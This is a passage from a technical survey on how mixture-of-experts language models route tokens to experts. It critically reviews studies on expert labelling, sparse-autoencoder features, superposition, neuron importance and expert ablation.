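| DeepSeekMoE-16B, text alone | 35.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, text alone | 35.2 | 29.5 | 42.3 |
| OLMoE, text alone | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B, with a prompt | 42.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, with a prompt | 51.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE, with a prompt | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

The prompt is an instruction to express the text in one word. "Both" is the similarity from the hidden states plus a constant times the similarity from the gate weights.

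Gate weights carry information about meaning. Li and Zhou call them complementary to hidden states, but each layer's gate weights are computed from that layer's hidden state and cannot contain information it lacks. Gate weights may have an advantage because they cover every layer, while the usual embedding covers only the last. Li and Zhou also tested hidden states from all layers, which scored 55.0 on similarity tasks, against 61.2 for gate weights. But they averaged the hidden states over layers, which loses differences between layers, and kept each layer's gate weights separate.

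Expert choices can reveal enough about a text to raise privacy concerns, and some researchers have recovered text from them.

### Geometry and meaning

Routing can reflect the geometry of the hidden states and still produce meaningful specialization, because the geometry itself can carry meaning. Suppose a model's hidden states have a direction for family words, and one expert's gate vector points along it. That expert then specializes in family words, even though the gate is following geometry. The linear argument only rules out a linear gate that sorts tokens by a property its scores cannot capture from their hidden states.

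The gate still matters. Given the same hidden states, one gate could separate tokens by the first entry of the hidden state and another by the second, and the experts would receive different tokens. During training, the experts also help shape the hidden states that later gates receive. The gate's exact form may matter less, since *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* reports that cosine and linear gates produced similarly coherent experts under the same training recipe.

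Experts whose inputs overlap may still specialize. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, fitted a 128-dimensional subspace to the hidden states each expert received in six models. The subspaces overlapped heavily, but those of the experts chosen for a token captured more of its hidden state than those of other experts that received similar numbers of tokens. This held in all 18 layers tested. A linear gate would tend to produce this result anyway, because it sends similar states to the same experts. The result still shows that the gate does not treat experts with overlapping inputs as interchangeable.

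A gate depends on only a small part of the hidden state. In the models that Ye and colleagues studied, the 2 percent of dimensions with the largest values were enough to predict the top expert 38 to 78 percent of the time, against 1 to 4 percent for random dimensions. Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding specialization is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, but this does not follow from the linear argument, because a person could learn that an expert receives nearly every comma without knowing what else the vector encodes. Naming what the relevant directions represent is the hard part. Lasy and colleagues made some progress on this in gpt-oss-20b, where features extracted from hidden states predicted expert choices with an F1 score of 0.73 (F1 accounts for both missed choices and false alarms, and a perfect predictor would get 1).

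## Explaining in words why an expert is chosen

Naming what a gate responds to takes a lot of reading. Qwen3-30B-A3B alone has 6,144 experts, 128 in each of 48 layers. Researchers therefore give the job to language models, a method called automated labelling. One model, the explainer, reads passages in which an expert ran and describes when that expert runs. Another model, the scorer, gets the description and some passages the explainer never saw, and predicts which of them activated the expert.

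The usual measure of success is F1. If TP is the number of active passages that the scorer recognizes, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A description of an expert can score well without explaining why the gate chooses that expert. For example, an expert that responds only to line breaks can look like a code expert.

### Labels for the moments of greatest impact

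Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models: OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because a large gate weight can go with a tiny output, they ranked examples by the weight times the length of the output vector:

impact = gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

In the earlier example of a comma in a contract, this gives 0.07 for expert A and 0.54 for expert B, even though A has the larger weight.

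The procedure has four steps:

1. Run two million tokens from the Pile through the model, in passages of 32 tokens.
2. Score each passage by an expert's highest impact on any token in it, and keep the 40 highest-scoring passages for each expert.
3. Show the explainer 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output promotes at its strongest tokens, according to the logit lens. Ask for a label of 3 to 12 words.
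4. Give the scorer the label, ten more of the expert's passages and ten top passages from other experts in the same layer.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, was used for both roles. Most labels scored above 0.8, and many in Qwen3 scored above 0.9. Herbst and colleagues sort the labels into a loose hierarchy. Experts in the early layers handle parts of words, such as the chemical endings "-amine" and "-ium". Those in the middle layers handle grammar, deeper ones specialist knowledge, and those in the last layers formatting. One expert in layer 14 of OLMoE promotes the vocabulary of role-playing games.

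Their best-known example is expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer, whose label scored a perfect 1.0. It is active in formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that encloses parts of a formula in nested brackets, and it promotes the closing brackets. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than subject specialists or processors of single tokens.

A score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, because a scorer that accepts all ten true passages and half of the ten false ones gets 20/25, or 0.8. The passages are also extreme cases. Two million tokens make 62,500 passages, so the top 40 are the top 0.06 percent. An OLMoE expert with an average load processes about 250,000 of those tokens, and its label may not fit most of them.

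Some labels barely distinguish neighbouring experts. In layer 1 of OLMoE, the labels of experts 7 and 8 both describe mid-word tokens in proper nouns and technical vocabulary, so neither label could be used to explain why the gate chose one expert over the other.

Herbst and colleagues also examined five labels that failed. For expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the explainer wrote that the expert predicts the second half of common abbreviations. The other passages included "j" before "ungle" and "C" before the colon of a file path. Using this label, the scorer accepted three of the ten true passages and none of the false ones, for a score of 6/13, or 0.46.

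A label can also score well while being wrong about why the expert is chosen. The label for expert 60 in layer 9, which describes proper names and places from non-Western cultures, scored 0.88. Herbst and colleagues looked more closely and found that the expert responds to groups of letters such as "iy" and "aw" and promotes groups that look similar. One passage it responds to strongly contains the company name GuruFocus. Letter groups like "iy" and "aw" are common in names from Asia and Africa, which would explain why the label predicts so well.

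### Triggers and targets

To check whether the labels describe what experts do, Herbst and colleagues took ten labels from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE and had Gemini write 20 new short texts for each label. Each text had a trigger, where the expert should run, and a target, a word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers then ranked the layer's experts by how much each expert's output directly raised the target's score.

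In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight, but only a first place is good evidence of its influence. OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the rest add nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all will rank in the top eight.

As a control, Herbst and colleagues used texts written for other experts. The labelled expert stayed idle on 80 percent of these, which they count as good separation. But if the gate had picked 8 of 64 experts at random, a given expert would have stayed idle 87.5 percent of the time, so the control texts triggered the labelled expert slightly more often than chance. The better evidence is that the expert ran consistently on the matched texts. This contrast shows that the labels can predict routing on new sentences.

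Herbst and colleagues call this evidence causal. It comes from calculating what each expert's output adds to a word's score. They did not switch off any experts, so the test cannot show whether the model would still have predicted the target without them.

### Specialization by depth

Labels are hard to compare across layers, so Herbst and colleagues also devised a numerical measure. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into k clusters of similar words, with k ranging from 10 to 5,000. For each expert, they compared P, the expert's distribution over the clusters, with Q, the average distribution for its layer:

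S = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and D(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

The score S is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a layer's tokens are split equally between two clusters and one expert receives tokens only from the first, that expert scores 0.31. The researchers subtracted from S the score an expert would get with the same number of tokens drawn at random.

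They applied this to the tokens each expert receives (routing specialization) and to the words its output promotes (functional specialization). The table gives the scores for three of the experts described above.

| Expert in OLMoE | Tokens received, 10 clusters | Tokens received, 5,000 clusters | Words promoted, 10 clusters | Words promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
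| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Letter groups in names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert receives nearly every kind of token but promotes very few kinds. Its label describes its output well, but the input tokens alone hardly explain why the gate selects it. The expert for letter groups shows the reverse pattern.

Routing specialization rises in the early layers, dips, and rises again in the middle of the model. Functional specialization rises steeply in the last layers, most steeply with 5,000 clusters. Part of this increase may come from the logit lens, which Herbst and colleagues themselves consider unreliable in early layers.

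They also argue that if experts covered broad subjects, the scores with ten clusters would be high. This argument is weak for two reasons. Dividing clusters into smaller ones can never lower S, so scores would tend to be higher with 5,000 clusters whatever the experts did. The ten clusters are also not subjects. One consists of word stems and includes "analys", "correl" and "walked", so an expert on biology would not stand out. The size of the increase is more informative. The LaTeX expert's functional score rises sevenfold, which means the expert favours particular words within the broad clusters.

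### Sparse autoencoders

Labels based on whole passages leave it to the explainer to guess which property of the text mattered. A sparse autoencoder offers a finer unit. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder computes one number per direction, and TopK keeps the largest few and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b and c so that x̂ comes close to x. Researchers call the entries of z features and hope that each one stands for a single property of the text, which they can name by reading the passages where it is active.

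Suppose hidden states have two entries, and an autoencoder without constants has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can represent the state (1.2, 1.6) as 2 times the third direction, with only one feature active. This is an example of superposition, because there are three features in two dimensions.

This suits a linear gate well. If d_f is the direction of feature f, the score for expert i is, apart from its constant and the autoencoder's error,

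βᵢ · x ≈ βᵢ · b + Σ_f z_f (βᵢ · d_f)

Each active feature adds its own amount to the score. With a gate vector of (1, −0.5), the state above scores 0.4, all from the third feature. This turns the gate's exact but unreadable formula into a list of contributions that a person may be able to name.

Lasy and colleagues used autoencoders with 32,768 features for OLMoE, 32 of them active per token, and 131,072 features for gpt-oss-20b, with 64 or 128 active. The autoencoders read the hidden state before each layer's attention step, whereas the gate reads it afterwards, so the autoencoders miss whatever attention adds.

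The features still predict routing well. The F1 score of 0.73 mentioned earlier comes from classifiers that use the features' numerical values, not their descriptions, to predict for every token whether each expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b will run. Predicting from the current token alone gave 0.30, and from the last two tokens 0.36. Using the 128 largest entries of the hidden state instead of 128 features gave 0.59. Layer 12 was one of the better layers, though. Across five layers, the features scored between 0.44 and 0.79. The lowest score was in layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructed the hidden state least accurately and the raw entries scored 0.56 to the features' 0.44.

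### One domain or several unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues use these features to test two hypotheses about how experts specialize. They call fine-grained categories of text, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, micro-domains. Text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so several must share an expert. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, those that share an expert are similar, so one expert might handle all of medicine. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, they are unrelated.

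They give two arguments for the superposed version. One is that micro-domains that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, because the expert seldom has to handle both at once. Similar micro-domains often occur together, so they would interfere more. This is plausible, but it leaves out a benefit of keeping similar micro-domains together. Anatomy and diseases, for example, may need much of the same processing, and an expert that handles both would have to learn it only once.

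The other argument is that load balancing pushes the gate to spread each subject over all the experts when the loss is computed over only a few texts at a time. OLMoE trained on batches of four million tokens, but the loss may cover only a small part of a batch at a time.

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predict each expert's selection, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They then counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. The average was 11.3 for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE. They take the domain hypothesis to predict a count of 1. Twenty features placed at random in 50 equal clusters would on average occupy

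50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

Experts' features are thus more alike than random ones, but much more varied than a single cluster.

The figure of 1 is too strict a standard. Each token in these models goes to one eighth of a layer's experts (4 of 32, or 8 of 64), so an average expert handles an eighth of all tokens. Even if the gate sent every cluster to a fixed group of experts, and the clusters were equally common, the average expert would serve about six clusters. The count also doesn't measure how closely related the clusters are, so those six could all belong to one broad subject. Anatomy, diseases and procedures could count as three clusters, and so could bruises, resistors and brand names. Eleven is still well above six, so the result is evidence against a tidy division by domain, though weaker evidence than a comparison with 1 suggests.

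The score also depends on the number of clusters, since no expert could score above 5 if there were five clusters instead of 50. The chance figure also assumes that the clusters are equally large. If ten of the 50 held 80 percent of the features, 20 random features would fall into only about 12 clusters, and the experts' features would be hardly more alike than random ones.

Another rule in the method could widen the spread. Lasy and colleagues assign each feature to at most one expert, the one whose selection it supports most. If four experts all specialized in medicine, the medical features would be divided among them, and each expert's list of 20 might have to include weaker, unrelated features. There are enough features to fill the lists, about 4,000 per expert in gpt-oss-20b and 512 in OLMoE, but few may be strong for a given subject. The rule could also narrow the spread by keeping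 very general features off most experts' lists. Lasy and colleagues do not report counts without the rule or with other clusterings, so we don't know whether it widens or narrows the spread, or by how much.

Predictions also improve as the classifier uses more features per token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 rises from 0.28 with one feature to 0.79 with 128. This shows that the choice of expert depends on many features, but those features could all belong to the same subject.

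Lasy and colleagues picked one expert at random in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. The gating network sends it words for injuries such as "bruised", symbols in code and formulas, the last parts of brand names, and words for electronic components such as diodes. Another expert receives instructions in C code and words for herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues accept that other researchers have found experts for particular languages or for refusing unsafe requests, but they argue that such findings show that an expert takes part in a task, not that it does nothing else.

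### RouterInterp in three steps

RouterInterp, the labelling method that Lasy and colleagues built on this idea, begins by finding the features that matter for each expert. For every token, it computes a margin, which is the expert's score minus the score it has to beat:

mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts. In the running example, A to D score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Expert B has to beat C's score of 0, so its margin is 1. Expert C has to beat B's score of 1, so its margin is −1, and the gate skips it.

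A feature's contribution is its activation times the rate at which the margin changes along the feature's direction. If a feature with an activation of 3 adds 0.5 to B's margin per unit, it contributes 1.5. Without it, B's margin would fall from 1 to −0.5, and the gate would no longer choose B. For each expert, RouterInterp averages a feature's positive contributions over tokens for which the gate chose the expert and subtracts the average over tokens for which it did not. It then keeps the 45 highest-ranking features for each expert. The contributions are gradient estimates that do not account for the autoencoder's error or for a change in which expert sets the threshold.

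In the second step, the method collects two sets of passages for each feature. The feature is active in both sets, but the gate chose the expert only in the first. This contrast is more useful than a comparison with random text. For a feature that is active on brackets, for example, the explainer has to find out which brackets lead the gate to choose the expert.

Finally, the explainer (Claude Sonnet 5) reads the passages, grouped by feature, and writes one description that merges overlapping patterns and keeps unrelated ones apart. For each expert, the scorer (GPT-5.6 Luna) receives 15 passages with tokens that went to the expert and 85 in which the expert never ran.

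Lasy and colleagues ran the same test on descriptions from simpler methods, including the one Herbst and colleagues used. The table gives F1 scores averaged over several layers. The first row gives the score for answering "active" every time.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always "active" | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
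| List of frequent pairs of tokens | 0.313 | – |
| Description of the frequent tokens | 0.352 | – |
| Description of the frequent pairs | 0.417 | – |
| Description of the passages with the highest gate weights | 0.417 | – |
| Label from the passages with the greatest impact | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

RouterInterp improves on the token lists by about 65 percent in gpt-oss-20b, though Lasy and colleagues give 57 percent in the abstract of the conference version. Length may account for some of its lead over the impact labels, because the prompt for those labels asks for 3 to 12 words, while a RouterInterp description covers up to 45 features. But descriptions of the passages with the highest gate weights had no such word limit and scored only 0.417, so grouping by feature seems to help.

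In absolute terms, the descriptions are still rough. In gpt-oss-20b, the scorer recognized 64 percent of the active passages, and 47 percent of the passages it accepted were correct. With 15 active passages out of 100, it would accept about ten correctly and eleven wrongly. Some errors may come from vague descriptions that even people disagree on. Two people who judged 150 examples agreed with each other on 81 percent, and people agreed with the scorer on 86 percent.

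The inactive passages may also make the test easier than ordinary use. If a gate picked experts at random and each ran on one token in eight, only 7 percent of 20-token passages would never activate a given expert. Passages that never activate an expert are therefore likely to be unusual, perhaps from a kind of writing that the expert rarely handles.

Descriptions score lower than classifiers that use the features directly. In layer 12, RouterInterp's descriptions scored 0.46 and the classifiers 0.73. Putting features into words probably loses information, but the gap doesn't measure that loss, because the classifiers predict single tokens and can use all 131,072 features.

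### Why 0.8 and 0.49 are not on the same scale

Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for most experts, and RouterInterp averages 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. It would be a mistake to conclude that the older labels are better. Consider a scorer that ignores the description and always answers "active". In the test by Herbst and colleagues, with ten active and ten inactive passages, it gets ten hits, ten false alarms and no misses:

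F1 = 20 / (20 + 10) ≈ 0.67

In the test by Lasy and colleagues, it gets 15 hits and 85 false alarms:

F1 = 30 / (30 + 85) ≈ 0.26

The balance of active and inactive passages also affects the score of a good description. Suppose a description leads the scorer to accept 80 percent of active passages and 10 percent of inactive ones. The same description then scores 16/19, or 0.84, on the balanced test and 24/35.5, or 0.68, on the other.

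The tests also differ in their examples. Herbst and colleagues drew the active passages from each expert's 40 strongest, while Lasy and colleagues used a wider range of passages in which the gate chose the expert. Lasy and colleagues also required their scorer to find a specific match in context, not just overlapping words. Under these conditions, new labels made by the impact method averaged 0.305 on OLMoE, only slightly above the score for always answering "active". For 19 percent of the experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero.

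This low score is evidence that the impact labels explain routing poorly. It is weaker evidence about how well they describe an expert's strongest effects, which the method selects for.

### One task or many triggers

An expert could perform a narrow task and still respond to several unrelated features. The two studies could reach these different results because they look at different tokens. Suppose the gate sends an expert 250,000 tokens for a dozen unrelated reasons, and the expert adds a long vector only when a LaTeX bracket is open. The 40 passages where the expert has the most impact would all be about LaTeX, while a sample of everything the gate sends it would show all dozen reasons. The real LaTeX expert is consistent with this explanation, since it receives tokens of all kinds.

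Some labels from Herbst and colleagues combine unrelated things, even though they come from the strongest passages. One expert in ERNIE-4.5 handles parts of taxonomic names and the Wikipedia metadata term "created". Another handles number sequences and phrases about school.

The two accounts do conflict over whether the inputs sent to an expert are related. Herbst and colleagues also found that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense networks do. They reason that an expert made of such neurons should perform one coherent task if the gate sends it a coherent family of inputs. The results from RouterInterp cast doubt on that condition, and without it, neurons that each respond to one thing could still serve many separate tasks.

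Researchers could settle whether an expert has one task or many by sampling its tokens at every level of impact, grouping them by feature and comparing what the expert adds for each group. The expert would have one task with several triggers if it promoted the same words after "bruised" as after "diode", and several tasks if it promoted different words. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by shared meaning or by the processing the tokens need.

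Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, built a tool that could help explain in words why an expert is chosen. They trained a separate dictionary of 512 features for each of 128 experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. In one version, an expert's features predict its output from its input, so they connect what triggers the expert with what it adds. These features accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the experts' outputs, against 12 percent when the researchers shuffled which dictionary belonged to which expert. Bistras and Johnson have not yet tested whether people can interpret the features.

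## What a chosen expert contributes to the output

An expert can process a token and barely change its hidden state. In the earlier example of a comma in a contract, expert A had the larger gate weight but added a vector of length 0.07, while expert B added one of length 0.54. If the hidden state has a length of 20, even B changes it by less than 3 percent.

The direction of the added vector matters as well. A language model scores each word by taking the dot product of the last hidden state with a vector for that word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside later layers and a rescaling step before the end, expert i changes a word's score by

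gᵢ(x) (Eᵢ(x) · c)

where c is the word's vector. Take two candidate words with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). An expert that adds (1, 1) raises both scores by 1, so the odds between the words stay the same. An expert that adds (0.3, −0.3) contributes a vector less than a third as long, yet it multiplies the first word's odds against the second by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

Herbst and colleagues used this kind of calculation in their trigger test. The calculation does not capture what later layers do with an expert's vector. To measure that, researchers have to change the model and run it again.

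### Inside an expert

Most current experts have a second filter of their own, after the gate. In the common SwiGLU design, neuron j of an expert computes two dot products with the hidden state and multiplies them, after passing one through a function called swish:

aⱼ = swish(uⱼ · x) (vⱼ · x), where swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each neuron also has an output vector wⱼ, and the expert's output is the sum of all the aⱼwⱼ. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. If the second dot product is 3, the neuron's activation is about 14.9 when the first is 5 and about −0.1 when the first is −5. When nearly all of an expert's neurons have activations this close to zero, the expert adds little, however large its gate weight.

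### Superposition in toy mixtures

A gate sends each expert only part of the data, so an expert's neurons may have fewer things to represent and less need for superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this in toy models in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025). Each input was a list of independent features, most of them zero, and the model had to compress it into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it.

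In the main comparison, the dense model compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. The mixtures divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and therefore had the most superposition. The number of features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose.

The dense model also reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that the dense model used superposition to represent more features in total. The mixtures were therefore cleaner partly because they represented fewer features.

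The measure may also exaggerate the trend. As written, the formula averages features per dimension over the experts, weighted by their average gate weights, and then divides by k. If the gate weights add up to one, as rescaled weights do, the division by k is unnecessary and would make the mixture with 20 experts, where k is 5, look five times less crowded than it is.

A second set of models had only two or three features, and each expert was as large as the whole dense model. The experts again showed less superposition. In the dense models, small changes in the data could cause an abrupt switch between ignoring a feature, giving it its own dimension and making it share one. The mixtures changed more gradually. But with two or three full-sized experts, they also had two or three times the capacity, which could explain the result without the gate.

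Chaudhari and colleagues compared what each expert stored with when it ran. They trained 100 mixtures of ten experts on 100 features, with ordinary random starting values. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one, and the rest represented two or more. The experts with one clean feature ran on 9.6 percent of all inputs, 17.9 percent of inputs that contained the feature, and 67.2 percent of inputs that contained only that feature. The gate's choices did reflect what these experts stored, but only weakly when several features occurred together, as they do in text.

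### Neuron probes in real models

Herbst and colleagues compared how cleanly individual neurons represent concepts in six mixtures and six dense language models. They used 58 concepts, such as verbs, denominators in formulas and function definitions in code. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They found the neuron whose average activation differed most between the two halves, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, on that neuron alone. They repeated this with groups of up to 64 neurons. If one neuron predicts a concept as well as 64 do, that neuron is probably dedicated to the concept.

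Single neurons often reached nearly perfect F1 scores in the mixtures but did much worse in the dense models. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtures that run a smaller share of their experts scored higher, with Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128) well above Mixtral (2 of 8).

These scores come from the best layer of each dense model and the best expert of each mixture, which gives the mixtures far more chances to score high by luck. The dense models have 16 to 36 layers, while Mixtral has 256 experts and Qwen3 has 6,144. Each expert is also tested on fewer tokens, because the researchers kept only those that the gate sent to it. With balanced routing, a Qwen3 expert would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens and be tested on a quarter of them, or 78. If every probe's true accuracy were 80 percent and the experts' results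 were independent, the best of 6,144 experts would score about 95 percent on 78 tokens. The best of 36 dense layers, tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82 percent.

Filtering by expert could also unbalance the sample. If 90 percent of the tokens an expert receives are verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" gets an F1 of 0.95 on them, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens, a high score could result from the gate's sorting rather than from the neuron.

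The same doubts apply to the trend with sparsity, because the sparser models in this comparison tend to have more experts to pick from. A fairer test would divide each dense layer into as many random groups of neurons as the mixture has experts, and score all the groups on balanced samples of equal size.

### Neurons that matter for a domain

Instead of asking what a neuron responds to, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much it adds. For one token, neuron j of expert i adds the vector gᵢaⱼwⱼ. Its importance for a domain is

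I = √(Σ (gᵢaⱼ)²) ‖wⱼ‖

where the sum runs over the domain's tokens, and gᵢ is zero whenever the gate skips the expert. If a neuron's output vector has length 2, and gᵢaⱼ is 0.3, 0 and 0.4 on three tokens, its importance is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

They applied this to six mixtures, with nine sets of texts covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They split each set in half and, for each half, selected the most important 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer. Two halves of the same set shared 58 to 74 percent of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Sets from different domains or formats shared 15 to 24 percent. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6 percent.

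Routing alone could produce some of this overlap, because neurons in a frequently chosen expert have more chances to contribute. To check, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if the same number of neurons were picked at random from each expert. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher. Texts from one domain therefore rely on the same experts and on the same neurons within them.

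These neurons are spread over experts that serve several domains. For example, if an expert has 40 neurons that each matter for only one domain, and ten of them are for code, code's share is 25 percent. That makes code overrepresented if its share across the layer is 11 percent, but the expert's other 30 neurons serve other domains. For a typical domain, the experts in which it was overrepresented made up 13 to 23 percent of a layer and held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that mattered for that domain alone. On new texts from the domain, the gate sent these experts a larger share of tokens than on other texts, by 4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 26 in Qwen3.

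This helps explain why counts of routed tokens give conflicting evidence on whether experts specialise by domain. An expert can receive more code than its neighbours because some of its neurons are useful for code, even though most of what it does is unrelated to code.

However, "domain" again includes format. Within the same subject or language, multiple-choice questions and free text shared only 35 percent of their top neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 percent.

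Zhou and colleagues also tracked neurons through OLMoE's training. Between consecutive saved versions, the experts' ranking by importance hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.99. The neurons' ranking changed more, with a correlation of 0.94, and these small changes accumulated, so the neurons' first and last rankings had a correlation of only 0.34. Neurons sometimes changed rank even when routing was nearly constant. An expert can therefore keep receiving much the same tokens but process them differently, which a record of routing would not show.

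### What removing an expert can prove

If a model gets worse at a task when researchers remove an expert, the rest of the model depended on that expert's output for those inputs. This is stronger evidence than any correlation, but the size of the drop can overstate or understate how much the expert contributes.

Redundancy makes experts look unimportant when they are tested one at a time. Suppose the right word's score is 8 higher than its only rival's, and experts A and B each contribute 4 of that lead. The right word's probability is 99.97 percent. Removing either expert lowers it only to 98.2 percent, but removing both lowers it to 50 percent. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, point to load balancing as one source of redundancy, since it forces the gate to spread similar tokens over several experts.

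Other experts may also compensate for a removed expert. If a researcher bars an expert before the gate chooses, the expert with the next-highest score runs instead and may do similar work. Later layers then receive a different hidden state, so their gates may choose different experts too. A small drop in performance shows that the model can work nearly as well without the expert, but the expert may still contribute a lot in the intact model.

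The opposite error occurs when removal causes damage unrelated to the expert's task. An expert might add nearly the same vector to every token. That vector carries no information about any particular token, but deleting it could badly disrupt the later layers, which were trained with it in place. Replacing the expert's output with its average would avoid this, because it removes only the part that varies between tokens.

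An ablation of experts needs a control that removes other experts for comparison. The best control experts run as often as the ablated ones on the same texts and add vectors of similar length. The ablation of the "standing committee" in DeepSeek-V2-Lite had no such control.

### Removing experts and neurons

Dai and colleagues tested how replaceable the experts in their small DeepSeekMoE model were. For each token, they barred the top-scoring fraction of experts and let the gate choose among the rest. The loss rose faster than in a larger GShard model that started with the same loss, so they concluded that DeepSeekMoE's experts were less redundant. They also switched off the shared expert and ran one more routed expert in its place, which raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414. Their dense model, with a tenth as many parameters, had a lower loss of 2.060. Missing shared knowledge may explain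 only part of the increase, since the change also removed a vector that had been present for every token.

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) make a nearly opposite claim in *MoE Lens*, a study of the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE. They report that the expert with the highest gate weight closely approximates all six chosen experts together. In some layers, the hidden state with only the top expert's output added had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the hidden state with all six outputs added.

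Both vectors include the hidden state from before the experts ran, which can make them similar whatever the experts add. For example, that state might be (10, 0, 0), with the top expert adding (0, 2, 0) and the other five together adding (0, 0, 3). The top expert supplies less than half of the layer's contribution, but the results with the top expert alone and with all six, (10, 2, 0) and (10, 2, 3), have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The added vectors alone, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3), have a cosine similarity of 0.55.

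The study's better evidence is that perplexity rose by only about 5 percent when the model ran one routed expert per token instead of six. This suggests redundancy, but 5 percent is not negligible for a language model. In the small models of Dai and colleagues, DeepSeekMoE's entire advantage over a GShard model of the same size was a loss difference of 0.059, or about 6 percent in perplexity. The two removal results are also compatible, because Dai and colleagues removed the highest-scoring experts, while *MoE Lens* kept the highest-scoring one.

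For each domain, Zhou and colleagues silenced the most important 10 percent of neurons in every layer. As controls, they silenced either a random 10 percent or the 10 percent that mattered least across all domains. The table gives some of the scores, in percent. In the last column, the neurons silenced for C-Eval and PubMedQA are those that mattered most on multiple-choice texts.

| Model and test | Intact | Least important removed | Random neurons removed | Domain's top neurons removed |
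|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, HumanEval (code) | 87.2 | 89.6 | 84.1 | 0.0 |
| OLMoE, HumanEval (code) | 37.2 | 34.1 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.4 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| OLMoE, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.2 | 69.5 | 54.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5, C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 84.4 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, PubMedQA (medicine) | 14.6 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 46.4 |

The ranking clearly identifies neurons that the model depends on, but it is less clear that the model depends on them for that domain in particular. Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model on tasks from the removed domain, and the removed sets included neurons also used in other domains. A model without its top code neurons might fail just as badly at mathematics and chat. In addition, the controls match the number of neurons removed but not the size of their outputs, and the top neurons are by definition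 the ones that add most.

The last row shows that accuracy scores can mislead. Qwen1.5-MoE became more accurate on medical questions after losing its most important medical neurons. The intact model answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. The damaged model answered mostly "yes" or "no", which is right more often, but a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 55.2 percent. Zhou and colleagues explain this and leave the result out of their comparison.

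Interventions on single experts are cleanest in the models of Ternovtsii and Bilak, whose 1,024 experts per layer have one neuron each. Silencing one expert in the sixth layer after the first cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent after the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Their result for places, mentioned earlier, came from a test with four categories of words, in which they barred the expert they had associated with each one:

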